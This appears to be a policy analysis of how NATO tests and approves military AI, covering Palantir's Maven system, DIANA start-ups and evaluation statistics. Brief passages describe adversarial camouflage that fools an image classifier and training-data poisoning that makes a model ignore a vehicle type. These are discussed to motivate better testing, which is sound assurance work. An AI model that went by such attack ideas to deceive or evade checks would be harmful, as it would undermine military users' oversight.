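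An enemy breaks this assumption. Suppose one camouflage pattern in 10,000 fools the classifier. A test with 59 patterns chosen at random would miss the problem more than 99% of the time. An enemy who found the pattern could paint it on every tank, and the classifier would miss them all. The buyer can pay experts to look for such patterns and set in the contract how long they should spend. If they find nothing after two weeks, the buyer has learned that an attack is probably not easy to find. The buyer can't turn that result into a success rate, because the next attacker may be more skilled or have more time.

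For some systems, nobody can say what a random sample would be. A headquarters that adopts a language model can't list every question its staff will ask next year, and the questions would change if a war began. Testers could choose 59 questions at random from last year's records, but a perfect score would only support a claim about questions like those. The same problem arises in testing a classifier that may encounter a vehicle no one has seen yet.

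The evidence also applies only to the version tested. If the supplier replaces the model, the new one may miss tanks that the old one found, even if it is better on average, so the buyer has to test again. The buyer can reuse the old photographs if the supplier hasn't trained the new model on them. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guide to testing during development, treats repeated testing as normal, with results continuing to inform the developers as the system changes.

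NATO faces the same difficulty with its planned innovation badge, a mark of assurance for products that have been through its trials. The badge applies to the configuration that NATO tested, and significant changes reduce its validity, according to UK Defence Journal. In May 2026 NATO and its members were still negotiating which updates would count as minor. This is hard to decide for a classifier, because retraining can change its behaviour without changing the interface.

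None of this arithmetic came from the STO, so if a NATO contract required 59 photographs, the number alone wouldn't be evidence of transition. The choice of photographs might be evidence if the buyer had asked for snowy scenes because an STO study found that snow caused errors.

### Cases that are hard to classify

Suppose a scientist from an STO task group joins a defence ministry and writes a policy that requires winter tests for all image classifiers. The scientist has carried knowledge into a new job, and the policy becomes a requirement once it governs a purchase. But the scientist may have learned how snow affects classifiers outside the task group. An early draft that cites the STO report, or an interview with the scientist, would support the connection. If the only evidence is a job history, an observer should record only a plausible case of knowledge carried over from the task group.

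A classified test can also be a real transition. If a navy uses an STO method to decide whether to accept a mine detector, the finding has reached the system when the detector enters service, even if the report remains classified. Outsiders would have to write "no public evidence" until someone disclosed the method's use. A minister's confirmation in parliament that the navy had used the method would be reasonable evidence, even without the scores. If the detector failed the test and the navy rejected it, the research would have been valuable, but it would not meet the definition because no system was fielded.

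A feature that a supplier developed independently of the research only resembles the finding, however close the match. A supplier might train several classifiers and treat disagreement between them as a warning, as an STO paper suggests, without having heard of the paper. Both might have taken the idea from the same academic work, which is especially likely with the robustness paper because the symposium's evaluator found no new methods in it. If a buyer reads the paper and then insists that the supplier keep the feature, the finding does count as reaching the system, because the research led to a requirement even though it didn't produce the component.

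GAO also describes how a technology may never enter a weapon system but still help create competition that improves the system or lowers its price. If an STO prototype lost such a competition, the component wouldn't count as reaching the fielded system, but the requirement would count if the buyer had raised the required score after seeing the prototype.

### What missing evidence shows

A failed search is stronger evidence that a finding was not used when a trace of its use would have been easy to find. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a contract contains a winter requirement based on STO research. If outsiders would see such a clause only 10% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 47%. If they would see it 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers it to about 9%. These percentages are illustrative, but most of NATO's contracts are probably closer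 to the first case, and a public handbook with a full reference list is closer to the second.

A trace can be missing because of poor record-keeping as well as secrecy. Most of the American programmes stopped tracking a technology when their funding for it ended or soon afterwards, so their officials often couldn't say whether anyone had used it. GAO recommended that the Pentagon require programmes to track outcomes. The Pentagon declined to make this a formal requirement and, GAO reported, was concerned that tracking hundreds of projects would take too much labour and time. GAO also found significant gaps in the Pentagon's data on research by small businesses. If NATO's records are similar, even a reader with every security clearance might not be able to find out whether a technology was used.

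"No public evidence" means that outsiders can see no evidence that a finding reached a fielded system. Concluding that it did not reach one requires more direct evidence, such as a complete test plan that includes no winter photographs, or proof that the buyer accepted the system before the research began.

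## What NCIA checked before AI entered NATO headquarters

MSS NATO is the most prominent AI system in NATO's headquarters. NCIA bought it, SHAPE uses it, and both have announced the main steps in its approval. It is therefore a good case for checking whether the STO's findings on trustworthy AI have influenced a common-funded system.

### From a requirement to 10,000 users

NCIA and Palantir completed the purchase of Maven on 25 March 2025, six months after NATO outlined the requirement. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) describes the procurement as one of the fastest in NATO's history. The allies agreed to buy from Palantir without a competition. SHAPE said Maven was already "active and proven" in nine NATO countries, according to *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (Rozouvan, 2025), a report for the defence publisher Janes.

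Use in nine countries is good evidence that the software runs and that staff find it helpful, but weaker evidence of how often its models make mistakes, because users in the field may never learn the right answer. A competition would have given NCIA a chance to run several products on the same test data. NCIA could still have tested Maven alone, but it would have had nothing to compare the scores with.

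Allied Command Operations (ACO) first tried the system in May 2025, during the exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE. That August, more than 100 people trained on it at the Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, which directs NATO's largest headquarters exercises. According to the Joint Warfare Centre (2025), Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who leads SHAPE's Task Force Maven, called the next exercise, STEADFAST DUEL, ACO's first real test of the technology.

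By March 2026 the software was running at SHAPE and at a joint force command in Brunssum, the Netherlands. A third headquarters, in Norfolk, Virginia, expected it that spring. *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes the Norfolk headquarters' deputy commander, Vice Admiral James Morley, as saying that NATO was still "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

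On 22 June 2026 MSS NATO reached what SHAPE calls full technical operational capability (*NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*, 2026). Four days later NCIA told SHAPE in a letter that the system had met all of ACO's requirements. Separately, the NATO Security Accreditation Board gave it full accreditation for NATO's classified network. David then put the number of users at more than 10,000, according to SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*.

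Press reports differ on what the June milestone was. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) drops the word "technical". Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, published on 30 November, mentions only an "initial operating capability" earlier in the year.

SHAPE's wording suggests how both could be partly right. The software did everything ACO had asked for, but NATO hadn't finished installing it. SHAPE wrote that the milestone "paves the way" for further use across ACO's subordinate headquarters. According to Forces News, everyone in ACO had access by November, and NATO still expected to extend the system to the rest of its organisation. The Forces News reporter may have had this wider roll-out in mind, or may have used the wrong term.

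On either account, MSS NATO is a fielded system. The accreditation allows staff to use it in missions as well as exercises, and thousands of staff have user accounts. But there is much more public information about its use in exercises than in missions, so outsiders know little about which real decisions the system has affected.

### What the platform does

A military headquarters has many separate computer systems. One might hold intelligence reports, another the list of proposed targets and a third the operations centre's log, each with its own vocabulary and access rules. MSS NATO combines their data. David's team connected 15 such systems in less than a year, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026), a report on his speech at a conference in Brussels.

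To combine the data, the platform first needs an ontology, which is a shared description of the things the data are about. In David's example, the ontology classifies a jet as an air platform with particular weapons. If another system calls the same aircraft a "fighter", software can recognise that both records concern the same kind of object. Applications use the combined data to draw a map, for example, or to send a proposed target from one officer to the next for approval.

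These applications use AI models for some tasks. A language model might summarise the day's intelligence reports, for example, and an image classifier might label vehicles in photographs. NCIA lists intelligence, targeting and planning among the platform's uses, but doesn't say which model does which task.

SHAPE says Palantir's platform supports any AI model, and names the French company Mistral AI and the American company Meta as example suppliers. SHAPE presumably means that engineers can connect any model, not that NATO would permit every one. Palantir's engineers provide the underlying software, and NATO's own staff build applications on it. David counted just under 50 of these applications in his Brussels speech and more than 50 in a social media post on 30 June.

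This openness makes it easier for NATO to replace a poor model, but harder to say what a test of "MSS NATO" has covered. If 50 applications could each use either of two language models, testers would face 100 combinations, and a third model would add another 50. The real number is probably much smaller, since many applications may use no language model and a tool that formats a slide needs little testing. But an approval can't cover a model that NATO connects later unless somebody tests that model too.

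### Three kinds of check

The June announcement reports two approvals, one for meeting ACO's requirements and one for security. NATO hasn't published enough detail to show whether either approval also covers the accuracy of the models.

Suppose a headquarters uses the platform to run a classifier on drone photographs. ACO's requirement might be that labels must appear on the shared map within ten seconds. A classifier that called every truck a tank could pass. If the requirement were instead that the classifier must find 95% of tanks and mislabel no more than 2% of trucks, the same classifier would fail. NCIA says in its letter that the system met all the requirements, which could be true whichever kind of requirement ACO set.

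The announcement also doesn't identify who did the testing. The experimentation branch of Allied Command Transformation normally carries out acceptance tests on common-funded systems before delivery. SHAPE says the platform was "tested extensively" over the previous year, including in exercises, but doesn't mention the branch or describe a test that could have stopped the purchase.

Security accreditation assessors typically want to know who can log in, how data might leak and how quickly someone can fix a weakness. They can learn all this without testing the classifier on a single image. David's team obtained its first authority to operate on the secure network in under six months, which he called a record, according to AFCEA.

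Security and model behaviour do overlap. An attacker who tampered with a model's training data could teach it to ignore one type of vehicle, making it both insecure and inaccurate. A careful assessor might therefore ask where each model came from and who could have altered it. The published accounts don't say whether the Security Accreditation Board asked this about the models from Mistral AI and Meta.

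Verifying a model would require evidence about its answers, such as a classifier's error rate on winter scenes or the share of a language model's summaries that leave out an important fact. The announcements by NCIA and SHAPE, and the reports by Rozouvan, SIGNAL Media and AFCEA, mention no error rate, robustness test or requirement that a model explain its output. They also do not report how MSS NATO performed against any of the six Principles of Responsible Use, even in a self-assessment.

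NATO may have done all of these things without publishing the results. It has good reason to keep some of them secret. If an enemy learned that the classifier misses tanks under a certain kind of net, it could use that net to hide its own. But NATO could disclose more general facts at little risk, such as whether a new model has to pass a test before anyone connects it, and who sets the pass mark.

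NCIA already runs a check of this kind for networks. In the exercise Steadfast Cobalt 25, 12 allied countries and 36 NATO entities connected their communications equipment, and NCIA's engineers verified every unit and service before it could join the shared network. They looked for faults such as mismatched software versions and small differences in encryption settings, which can stop two systems from connecting. Two of the engineers described the process in NITECH, the agency's magazine.

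The engineers' job was easier than testing AI models in one respect, because two radios either exchange a message or they don't, so nobody has to set a tolerable error rate. But the way the exercise is organised would suit AI models quite well, because it has a named authority, a fixed point for testing, and a rule that nothing joins until it has passed.

### The "not for targeting" tag

The most concrete safeguard NATO has described concerns the use of images. Countries often attach conditions to the intelligence they share. A country might send NATO a commercial satellite image marked "not for targeting", perhaps because the company that took it doesn't allow such use. Staff officers have to notice the marking and respect it.

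The MSS NATO software can do this for them. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's chief of AI, told SIGNAL Media that he can keep the image out of targeting workflows by adding a tag to its metadata (the descriptive information stored with it), so "you can't even make the mistake anymore".

That is a strong guarantee for a correctly tagged image, because the software hides it based on the tag alone, regardless of the weather or what the image shows. Testers could search for a tagged image in each targeting workflow and confirm that it doesn't appear. They wouldn't need 59 photographs, because the program applies the same rule to every image instead of estimating something about each one.

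The guarantee depends on people applying the tag. If, for example, countries share 10,000 images that NATO may not use for targeting and staff forget to tag 1% of them, 100 of those images remain available for targeting even though the software worked as designed.

The tag also has to stay attached to the data. Lubecke says that the platform binds such restrictions to the data cryptographically, which should let software detect whether somebody has removed or altered them, though not whether they were correct in the first place. Rozouvan reported that David has said the system complies with STANAGs 4774 and 4778, NATO's standards for writing security labels and binding them to data.

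Every targeting application must also comply with the tag. Testers could check them all before release if there were only a few, written by one supplier, but in NITECH, David described new applications emerging "almost every day" from NATO's own staff. The platform might enforce the rule centrally so that no application could bypass it, which would be safer. Lubecke's description is consistent with this design but doesn't show whether the platform uses it.

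Information derived from an image is harder to control. A language model with access to image labels might write in an intelligence summary that six armoured vehicles are parked beside a certain bridge. The labels came from a tagged image, but the summary is a new document. If the restriction doesn't carry over to it, a targeting officer could read the summary and propose a strike on the bridge without seeing the image. The platform records where its information came from, so it could apply the restriction to the summary, but Lubecke doesn't say whether it does.

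Another NATO command, Allied Command Transformation, has run into the same difficulty. Its *Scaling Innovation Across the Alliance* (2026) says that AI systems copy selected data to search it faster, and that access controls have to apply to the copies too. No software can control what an analyst remembers after looking at the picture.

The tag also doesn't improve accuracy. A country might clear an image for targeting, and a classifier might still label a school bus in it as a troop carrier.

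Neither Lubecke nor SIGNAL Media connects the tag with an STO study, and the tag can be explained without one. NATO's members restricted the use of shared intelligence long before the alliance bought AI, and the task force has implemented that restriction in software. The labelling standards may have drawn on earlier research, but that would be research on information security, not trustworthy AI.

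### Data controls, exercises and accountability

NATO and Palantir argue that the platform makes the use of AI more accountable. Their argument rests largely on *data lineage*, a record of where each piece of information came from and which application changed it, how, and when. In NITECH, David calls this record an audit trail. Commanders can use it to check the data behind an AI recommendation, and he concludes that it meets the need to be able to explain any decision.

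The other part of the case is NATO's control over the software. Fiona Bradley of Palantir told SIGNAL Media that NATO owns the software, hosts it on its own networks and operates it with its own personnel. David added that NATO controls all revisions and updates.

Lineage is useful when data turn out to be wrong. If a radar has been reporting every aircraft two kilometres too far north, staff can search for each map and recommendation that used its readings. They might never find them all if the readings had been copied into slides and emailed to hundreds of people. Control over updates also matters, because a test result applies only to the version tested. David doesn't say whether NATO repeats its tests before it accepts an update.

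Explaining a decision takes more than a list of sources. Suppose a language model reads 40 reports and recommends moving a battalion. The lineage record shows which reports it read, but not that it relied mainly on the twelfth or missed the word "not" in the thirty-first.

An investigator could learn more by removing each of the 40 reports in turn and rerunning the model. If two reports contain the same decisive fact, removing either one changes nothing, so the investigator would also have to test all 780 pairs. Many language models give different answers from one run to the next, and with those models each test needs repeating. This is feasible for one important decision if the platform has saved the exact model version, instructions and settings, but it would be too slow for a staff officer who has ten minutes to accept or reject the advice.

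The lineage record closely resembles the documentation that, according to the 2021 robustness paper, commanders would need. But Bradley says Palantir has focused on integrating, managing and securing data for two decades, which would mean the work began well before the paper. Without a document connecting the paper to Palantir's work, the most likely explanation is that the company already sold what the scientists recommended.

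In October 2026, a dispute over American technology in Ukraine raised the further question of whether Palantir or the US government could switch Maven off. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in the UK and Europe, said neither could, according to the Reuters report *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (Gray, 2026). He said customers had "full operational control" and could run the software without Palantir's staff.

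If he is right, NATO depends less on its supplier's goodwill than some European politicians fear. The allies' principle of governability concerns a different switch, the one that lets people stop a system when it behaves in unintended ways. An operator in full control can presumably disconnect a bad model, but first has to notice that it is bad. To notice that a classifier now misses one tank in five instead of one in twenty, somebody has to keep measuring how often it misses.

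Exercises could supply such measurements because the directors know exactly where each simulated unit is, whereas nobody has that information about the enemy in real operations. The directors could compare each unit's true position with what the platform showed, count the units that were missing or invented, and record how often officers accepted a wrong recommendation. After two or three exercises, NATO would have error rates for a task close to real staff work. The published accounts of the STEADFAST exercises include no such scores.

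The Joint Warfare Centre's commander, Major General Ruprecht von Butler, described what his staff tested in STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026. According to SHAPE, the platform automated the scripting of events and the responses of the opposing forces. These are tasks for the people who run an exercise. Success at them shows that the software can help write a convincing war game, but does not establish that it can find a real enemy.

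Using a language model to write the simulated intelligence reports could make the exercise a worse test. If a similar model then summarises them, it gets clean prose in a familiar style, while real reports contain spelling mistakes, contradictions and deliberate lies. The exercise directors could avoid this by having people write some of the events.

Measuring the classifier's error rate will matter more if people inspect fewer of its results, because an officer who examines every label can catch some mistakes before they cause harm. Lubecke told SIGNAL Media that machines in future land warfare would have to communicate directly, with people involved only "when they have to" but keeping enough control to change the course of a fight. David has spoken of connecting a multinational "sensor-shooter kill chain", the sequence from detecting a target to attacking it.

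Like NATO, the Netherlands has said more about data than about models. Its armed forces also use Palantir's software, with three safeguards, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026), a letter to parliament. Only screened Dutch employees of Palantir may access the network, the data stay in a private cloud under Dutch control, and Palantir's staff take no part in operations and see only metadata. None of these safeguards checks whether the models' outputs are correct. However, in an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the ministry promised technical measures to validate the outputs of AI models before operational use, for example by starting in a simulation.

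### Tools built inside NATO

When NATO develops its own tool, it can apply a research finding to it without negotiating with a supplier. One such tool is the Joint ISR (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance) Asset Planner, which helps staff decide which aircraft, drone or other sensor should collect each piece of information.

A commander might want a photograph of a bridge before noon, radar coverage of a port overnight and a search for vehicles in a forest. Staff have to match each request to a suitable sensor that is free and within range. The number of possible assignments grows very quickly. Three sensors and five requests allow 243 ways to assign one sensor to each request, which an officer could check by hand, but 20 sensors and 50 requests allow about 10^65.

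A planner of this kind is easier to verify than a classifier in one way, because staff can check any plan it proposes against the facts, such as whether a drone would have to be in two places at once. It's harder to tell whether a better plan exists. A tester could give the planner and an experienced team the same past requests and compare how many each satisfied.

NATO Allied Command Transformation described the tool's progress on 18 February 2026. The developers had adapted it to the needs of Allied Air Command, shown it to users, who liked it, and begun to release small updates in response to their comments. They were also defining a connection to the second version of INTEL FS, NCIA's system for NATO's intelligence staff, and planned to build and test that connection within weeks. A demonstration at the end of 2025, called SHINE, had shown that more work was needed on the AI component,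 which was meant to automate the planning, both in advance and as events unfold.

That admission is more informative than most of what NATO has published about MSS NATO, because it identifies a component that fell short in a demonstration and that the developers were changing. It leaves out what went wrong and how good the component has to be before headquarters may rely on it. In February the planner was still under development. Allied Air Command's feedback on successive versions came from real users, but giving feedback isn't the same as using the software in real operations.

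The STO task group SAS-158 worked on the same problem when it designed a method for planning the use of many sensors. The command's article doesn't mention the group. The developers may have read its report or started from the commercial scheduling software that airlines and delivery companies use. If the planner's documentation cited the SAS-158 method, and Allied Air Command then used the planner for real missions, that would be one of the clearest cases of NATO's AI research reaching a fielded system.

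The same command has a prototype called MDO AI, which searches doctrine and operational documents to answer staff officers' questions. Its developers concluded that the AI has to find the right material and explain what it used, and that connecting the documents wasn't enough. This explainability is practical but limited. An officer can read the cited paragraph and judge the answer, but wouldn't see a relevant paragraph that the search had missed. In 2026 the developers turned from the single prototype to the data and security arrangements that such tools need.

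NCIA's own AI work is harder to follow, partly because some of it happens inside Palantir's platform, MSS NATO. According to the Joint Warfare Centre, the agency's data engineers, programmers and analysts help develop the platform with colleagues from Allied Command Transformation. In November 2025 NCIA also took part in the platform's first hackathon, where five teams chosen from 31 proposals had a day of training and three days to build software (NCIA, 2025). Some of the resulting tools may now be in daily use. The published accounts don't cover which applications NCIA's staff wrote, what those applications do or how anyone tested them.

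NCIA's staff may well know the research. The academic collection *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* includes a chapter by Michael Street and Sandro Bjelogrlic on applying responsible AI principles to military products and services. Both have worked at the agency. Their expertise makes it plausible that research has influenced NCIA's choices, but it doesn't show which idea affected which system.

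### Where the cases fall on the scale

The table applies the five degrees of transition to these cases. No published account connects any of the cases to a particular STO finding, so the last column gives the degree each could reach if evidence of a connection emerged.

| Case | Position in 2026 | Closest connection to STO research | Possible degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACO's requirements for MSS NATO | NCIA confirmed that the system met them all | None reported, and the requirements are unpublished | 3, or 4 if a failed model test could have blocked acceptance |
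| Security accreditation | Granted in full | None reported | 4, for a finding about security |
| "Not for targeting" tag | Described by the task force as working | None reported | 5 |
| Data lineage | Part of the platform | Resembles a recommendation from 2021 | 5, but the dates make this unlikely |
| Applications built by NATO staff | About 50 | NCIA's experts may know the research | 1, or 5 for a particular application |
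| Joint ISR Asset Planner | Under development in February | Same subject as SAS-158 | 5, once staff use it for real work |
| MDO AI | Prototype | Cites its sources, as research on explainability would favour | 1, until NATO fields it |

The lack of evidence means more in some rows than in others. Public facts suggest there was no transition only in the data lineage row, because Palantir was working on that problem so early. They don't favor either conclusion about ACO's requirements, because NATO hasn't published the text.

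### What NCIA plans to buy

NATO's use of AI goes well beyond Maven. EconoTimes' *NATO Agency Chief Urges Faster Military Technology Adoption* (2026) and a related story it links to report OpenAI's statement that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month in cybersecurity work with its models. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. Reading that much text in a month would take more than 90,000 people working full time. Much of it is probably computer code and network records, but people can't check all of such a system's work, so they have to test it on samples or rely on other software to catch its mistakes.

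NCIA plans more purchases. In November 2026 Dylan Browne, the agency's general manager, opened its conference in İzmir, Türkiye, by announcing €2.7 billion in business opportunities over the next two years in AI, cybersecurity, cloud computing, command and control, and space. He didn't say how much of the total would go to AI.

Browne asked suppliers for secure technology that works with other allied systems and arrives on time and within budget, EconoTimes reported. A classifier that fails in snow could still meet all four conditions. The tenders will be more detailed than a speech, and some may set error rates or require tests against deliberate attack. If those requirements matched the terms of an STO study, outsiders could for the first time trace a finding from a NATO report to an NCIA contract.

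## The DIANA accelerator and trials at sea

A start-up with an AI tool can apply to DIANA instead of waiting for an NCIA tender. DIANA pays companies to adapt their products to military needs and then helps them find a buyer. In July 2026 it chose ten companies to build additions to MSS NATO, so some of the next AI tools in NATO's headquarters may arrive this way. A second programme, Task Force X, tests uncrewed boats and other new equipment in real operating conditions. The STO's maritime research centre is the technical lead for its Arctic trials.

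### From a challenge to a contract

Allied leaders agreed to launch DIANA at their 2021 summit, according to NATO's *Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA)* (2025). Each year DIANA publishes challenges, short descriptions of military problems, and invites companies to propose products that would help. One challenge for 2027 concerns communication and navigation where satellite signals are unreliable.

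NATO DIANA judges proposals in three rounds. In the first, evaluators score a short proposal on its validity, feasibility, coherence, fit with the challenge, and potential for both civilian and military use. In the second, they read a longer proposal and add criteria such as novelty, military relevance and commercial viability. Companies that pass both present to a panel. A product must have reached at least technology readiness level 4, which means it works in a laboratory.

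Universities and non-profit groups can't apply to DIANA. If a university team in an STO task group invented a better way to test image classifiers, it would have to find or start a company to sell it. The company would then have to persuade evaluators that the method was commercially viable, which is probably harder for a test method than for a drone.

Selected companies receive €100,000 and spend six months working with mentors, military users and one of 16 accelerator sites. They can also use DIANA's test centres. A few then enter the "Mission Track", where they receive up to €300,000 more to demonstrate their product and work out how an armed force might buy it.

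DIANA can also arrange the contract through its Rapid Adoption Service. A country with a military need asks DIANA to find a suitable company, and the two write a specification. DIANA then awards a research or prototype contract on the country's behalf, and other allies can join. If the prototype succeeds, the country can buy the finished product without another competition. In Brainport Eindhoven's *DIANA aims to convert European innovations into military capability*, DIANA's general counsel, Thomas McSorley, counted five of these joint arrangements.

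The specification is the best place in this process to use a research finding, because the product and its user have been identified by then and changes are still easy to make. If the specification for a classifier required only a successful demonstration, with no winter requirement, the country could buy the classifier without ever comparing its winter scores with a rival's.

### How many companies reach an armed force

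For the 2026 programme, DIANA chose 150 of the 3,680 companies that applied, according to DSEI Gateway's *NATO DIANA downselects record number of companies for 2026* (2025). By September, 15 of the 150 had reached the Mission Track (NATO DIANA, 2026). The year before, DIANA had chosen 74 companies from 2,600 submissions, and 14 of them moved on to the equivalent stage, according to Cowan's *NATO's DIANA moves to Phase 2 with focus on rapid adoption*. DIANA thus doubled its intake but added only one place at the later stage, so the share of chosen companies that reached it fell from about 19% to 10%.

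DIANA's grants for 2026 total €15 million for the first stage and €4.5 million for the second, together about 1.5% of the value of the contracts NCIA awarded in 2025. DIANA can help a small company get started, but an armed force has to pay for anything on a military scale.

There seems to be no public total for contracts with armed forces, so outsiders can't work out what share of DIANA's companies have won one. DIANA has publicised individual cases. Its *DIANA at the NATO Summit* reports that Lobster Robotics signed with the Dutch defence ministry during the 2025 summit, and headlines on its *Press & Media* page report the contract with Microamp and the installation in Denmark. The table adds two cases that DIANA has described in more detail.

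| Company | Customer | Product | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobster Robotics | Netherlands | Autonomous underwater vehicles | Prototyping contract, June 2025 |
| MyLanguage | United Kingdom | Speech translation without a network | Pilot trials, December 2025 |
| HonuWorx | Canada | Uncrewed deep-sea vehicles | Engineering study, April 2026 |
| Microamp | United Kingdom | High-frequency 5G equipment | Contract, May 2026 |
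| A DIANA company | Denmark | Quantum encryption | Installed in the defence ministry, May 2026 |

The Danish case is the closest to a fielded system, but it involves encryption rather than AI. HonuWorx has been paid for a study, including a detailed simulation, of how to make its vehicle work at greater depths. Only MyLanguage sells a product that is plainly AI, although the underwater vehicles may well use machine learning to interpret their sensor data.

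No public account names a DIANA company whose product came from, or was tested against, an STO finding on trustworthy AI. Companies have little reason to advertise such a link even when it exists. For example, a founder who had served on a task group would be more likely to mention customers than a technical report.

### The complaint about contracts

Critics say DIANA has put too little new technology into users' hands. James Appathurai, then its interim managing director, replied in DSEI Gateway's *NATO DIANA* (2025) that governments had signed a range of contracts with DIANA's companies, and that large defence contractors had bought some of them or begun working with them. The article gives Lobster Robotics as an example and adds that the company has since worked closely with the Estonian Navy.

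Appathurai also counted it as a success when a company's technology matured through work with test centres, mentors and military users. That is a fair aim for an accelerator, but it doesn't answer the critics, because a mature product can still go unused. His proposal to judge DIANA partly by how quickly its companies win contracts was stronger. DIANA could publish that figure every year without revealing secrets.

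The dates partly support the critics. DIANA launched its first challenges in June 2023 and did not award its first research and development contract on behalf of an ally until April 2026, when it contracted HonuWorx (NATO DIANA, 2026). But the contracting service is newer than the accelerator, and the service had already arranged the British trial of MyLanguage. Military purchases often take longer than three years, so the early companies may still succeed.

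Supporters of DIANA have sometimes counted places on its programme rather than sales. In March 2026 the Government of Canada's *Canada advances defence innovation through NATO DIANA* (2026) reported that Canadian companies had won 22 of the 150 places. This is good news for Canadian industry, but a place only gives a company an opportunity to sell. A Canadian briefing note by Price (2025) called DIANA a major success but argued that many parts of its process needed improvement.

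### Translation for field medics

The MyLanguage trial shows where research on trustworthy AI could enter a DIANA contract. The British military wanted voice translation for medical work in places without a network or an interpreter. The Californian company MyLanguage offers this in 23 languages. DIANA's legal, commercial and adoption teams wrote the specification with two British defence bodies, J-Hub Medical and Commercial X, and the trial began as Project VERITAS, according to NATO DIANA (2025).

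A translation error could be dangerous here. If a patient says "I am not allergic to penicillin" and the program drops the "not", the medic withholds a useful drug. If the patient says "I am allergic to it" and the program adds a "not", the medic may give a drug that kills the patient. A translator that works well in a quiet office may make more of these mistakes beside a helicopter, or when a patient is in pain and speaks a regional dialect.

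To be 95% confident that the program translates at least 99% of important medical sentences correctly, the buyer would need 299 test sentences without an error, as with the photographs. If English is one of the 23 languages and the program always translates between English and one of the others, there are 44 directions to test. Testing each direction would take 13,156 sentences in total, and more to test noise and dialects separately. Pooling all the languages would take fewer sentences, but the buyer could miss a language in which the program performs badly.

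The program could also help the medic notice mistakes by translating its output back into English. If it turned "fifteen milligrams" into "fifty" and then correctly translated "fifty" back, the medic would see the error. But this check wouldn't catch every mistake, because the English would look fine if the program had misheard an ambiguous word and made the same mistake in both directions.

DIANA's announcement mentions security, the number of languages and not needing interpreters, but it gives no error rate. The specification may contain one, and the British medical staff would have had good reason to ask for it.

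### What DIANA asks of AI products

DIANA's published scoring criteria do not mention explainability or robustness by name. An evaluator could consider them under "validity" or "feasibility", and an engineer who knew the STO's work might ask how a classifier had performed in winter, but the rules do not require evaluators to ask.

DIANA gives applicants similar advice. NATO DIANA (2026), a guide to writing a strong application, lists pilots, revenue, field tests, user feedback and technical validation among the evidence applicants can offer. It mentions user trust as a constraint on adoption, alongside security standards and procurement. Revenue is useful evidence that customers like a product but poor evidence of how it withstands deliberate attack, because few commercial customers face enemies who try to deceive it, for example by painting vehicles to fool a camera.

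None of DIANA's ten challenges for 2026 was about assuring AI, judging by the summaries in techUK's *NATO's 2026 DIANA Innovation Challenges Announced* (2025). In one, DIANA did ask for "operational robustness", but in sensing, navigation and communications under electronic interference. This is robustness in the ordinary engineering sense, such as a radio's resistance to jamming, and asking for it doesn't require research on machine learning.

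The 2027 challenges come closer to trustworthy AI. One calls for "trusted, scalable, multi-domain autonomy", according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *NATO Defence Innovation Accelerator (DIANA) 2027 cohort* (2026). Its examples include vehicles that navigate safely with poor satellite signals, uncertain maps and unknown terrain, which in effect requires robustness. A company could achieve this with machine learning or with better maps and an inertial sensor, and DIANA would presumably accept either. The summary doesn't define "trusted", so the full challenge document or the evaluators would have to provide a test for it.

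DIANA offers verification as a service. Companies can use its test centres to "test, verify and validate their solutions against end-user needs", and they can compete for extra money to do so. This helps a company that already worries about how its system performs in snow, but one that hasn't considered snow may use the same centre only to show that its camera survives being dropped.

In their 2024 AI strategy, the allies said they wanted to use DIANA's test centres in an alliance-wide system for testing AI. DIANA now has more than 200 centres, up from 182 in early 2024, but these include places that test medical devices, satellites and batteries. DIANA describes them as a single general network. An AI testing network may exist within it, or in arrangements known only to governments and companies, so its present state is uncertain.

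For AI, the number of centres would matter less than whether they agreed on a method. Suppose a centre in Norway reports that one classifier finds 82% of tanks, and a centre in Greece reports 97% for another. The Greek result may reflect a better classifier or sunnier photographs. A buyer couldn't tell which unless both centres used the same secret set of photographs and the same scoring rules.

### Ten additions to Maven

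In April 2026 DIANA launched a special challenge, Decision Superiority for NATO Warfighters, to find software that could improve MSS NATO and similar platforms. Companies had about two weeks to apply. According to NATO DIANA's *FAQ*, products had to be at readiness level 7 or higher, so each company needed evidence that its product worked in an operational environment.

The challenge covers some of the most sensitive uses of AI in a headquarters. NATO DIANA's *Decision Superiority for NATO warfighters* (2026) lists desired effects that include identifying and prioritising targets, supporting decisions to engage them, and extracting information from satellite images and video. But it sets no error rate or robustness test for these uses, and it does not require tools to explain their output.

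DIANA illustrated the challenge with a story about a crisis on NATO's eastern flank. Radar picks up a small, fast drone near a civilian airport. The platform combines the radar data with coarse video, calculates "with high probability" that the drone is an enemy attack drone, and requests a commander's permission to neutralise it. Analysts are responsible for checking the source and reliability of the data.

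A commander would need to know what that probability is based on. Suppose the software recognises 95% of attack drones and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If one drone in 100 near airports is an attack drone, 10,000 sightings would include 100 attack drones and 9,900 harmless ones. The software would flag 95 of the attack drones and 495 of the harmless ones, so only about 16% of its alarms would be real. If half the drones were hostile, as they might be during an invasion, 95% of the alarms would be real.

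The same radar echo can justify very different probabilities, depending on how common the software assumes attack drones to be. An officer who can see that assumption can question it. Testers can also check the software's *calibration*, meaning whether its stated probabilities are accurate, by collecting the cases in which it gave 90% and counting whether about nine in ten were hostile. The STO's 2021 robustness paper is relevant because coarse video leaves uncertainty that more training can't remove.

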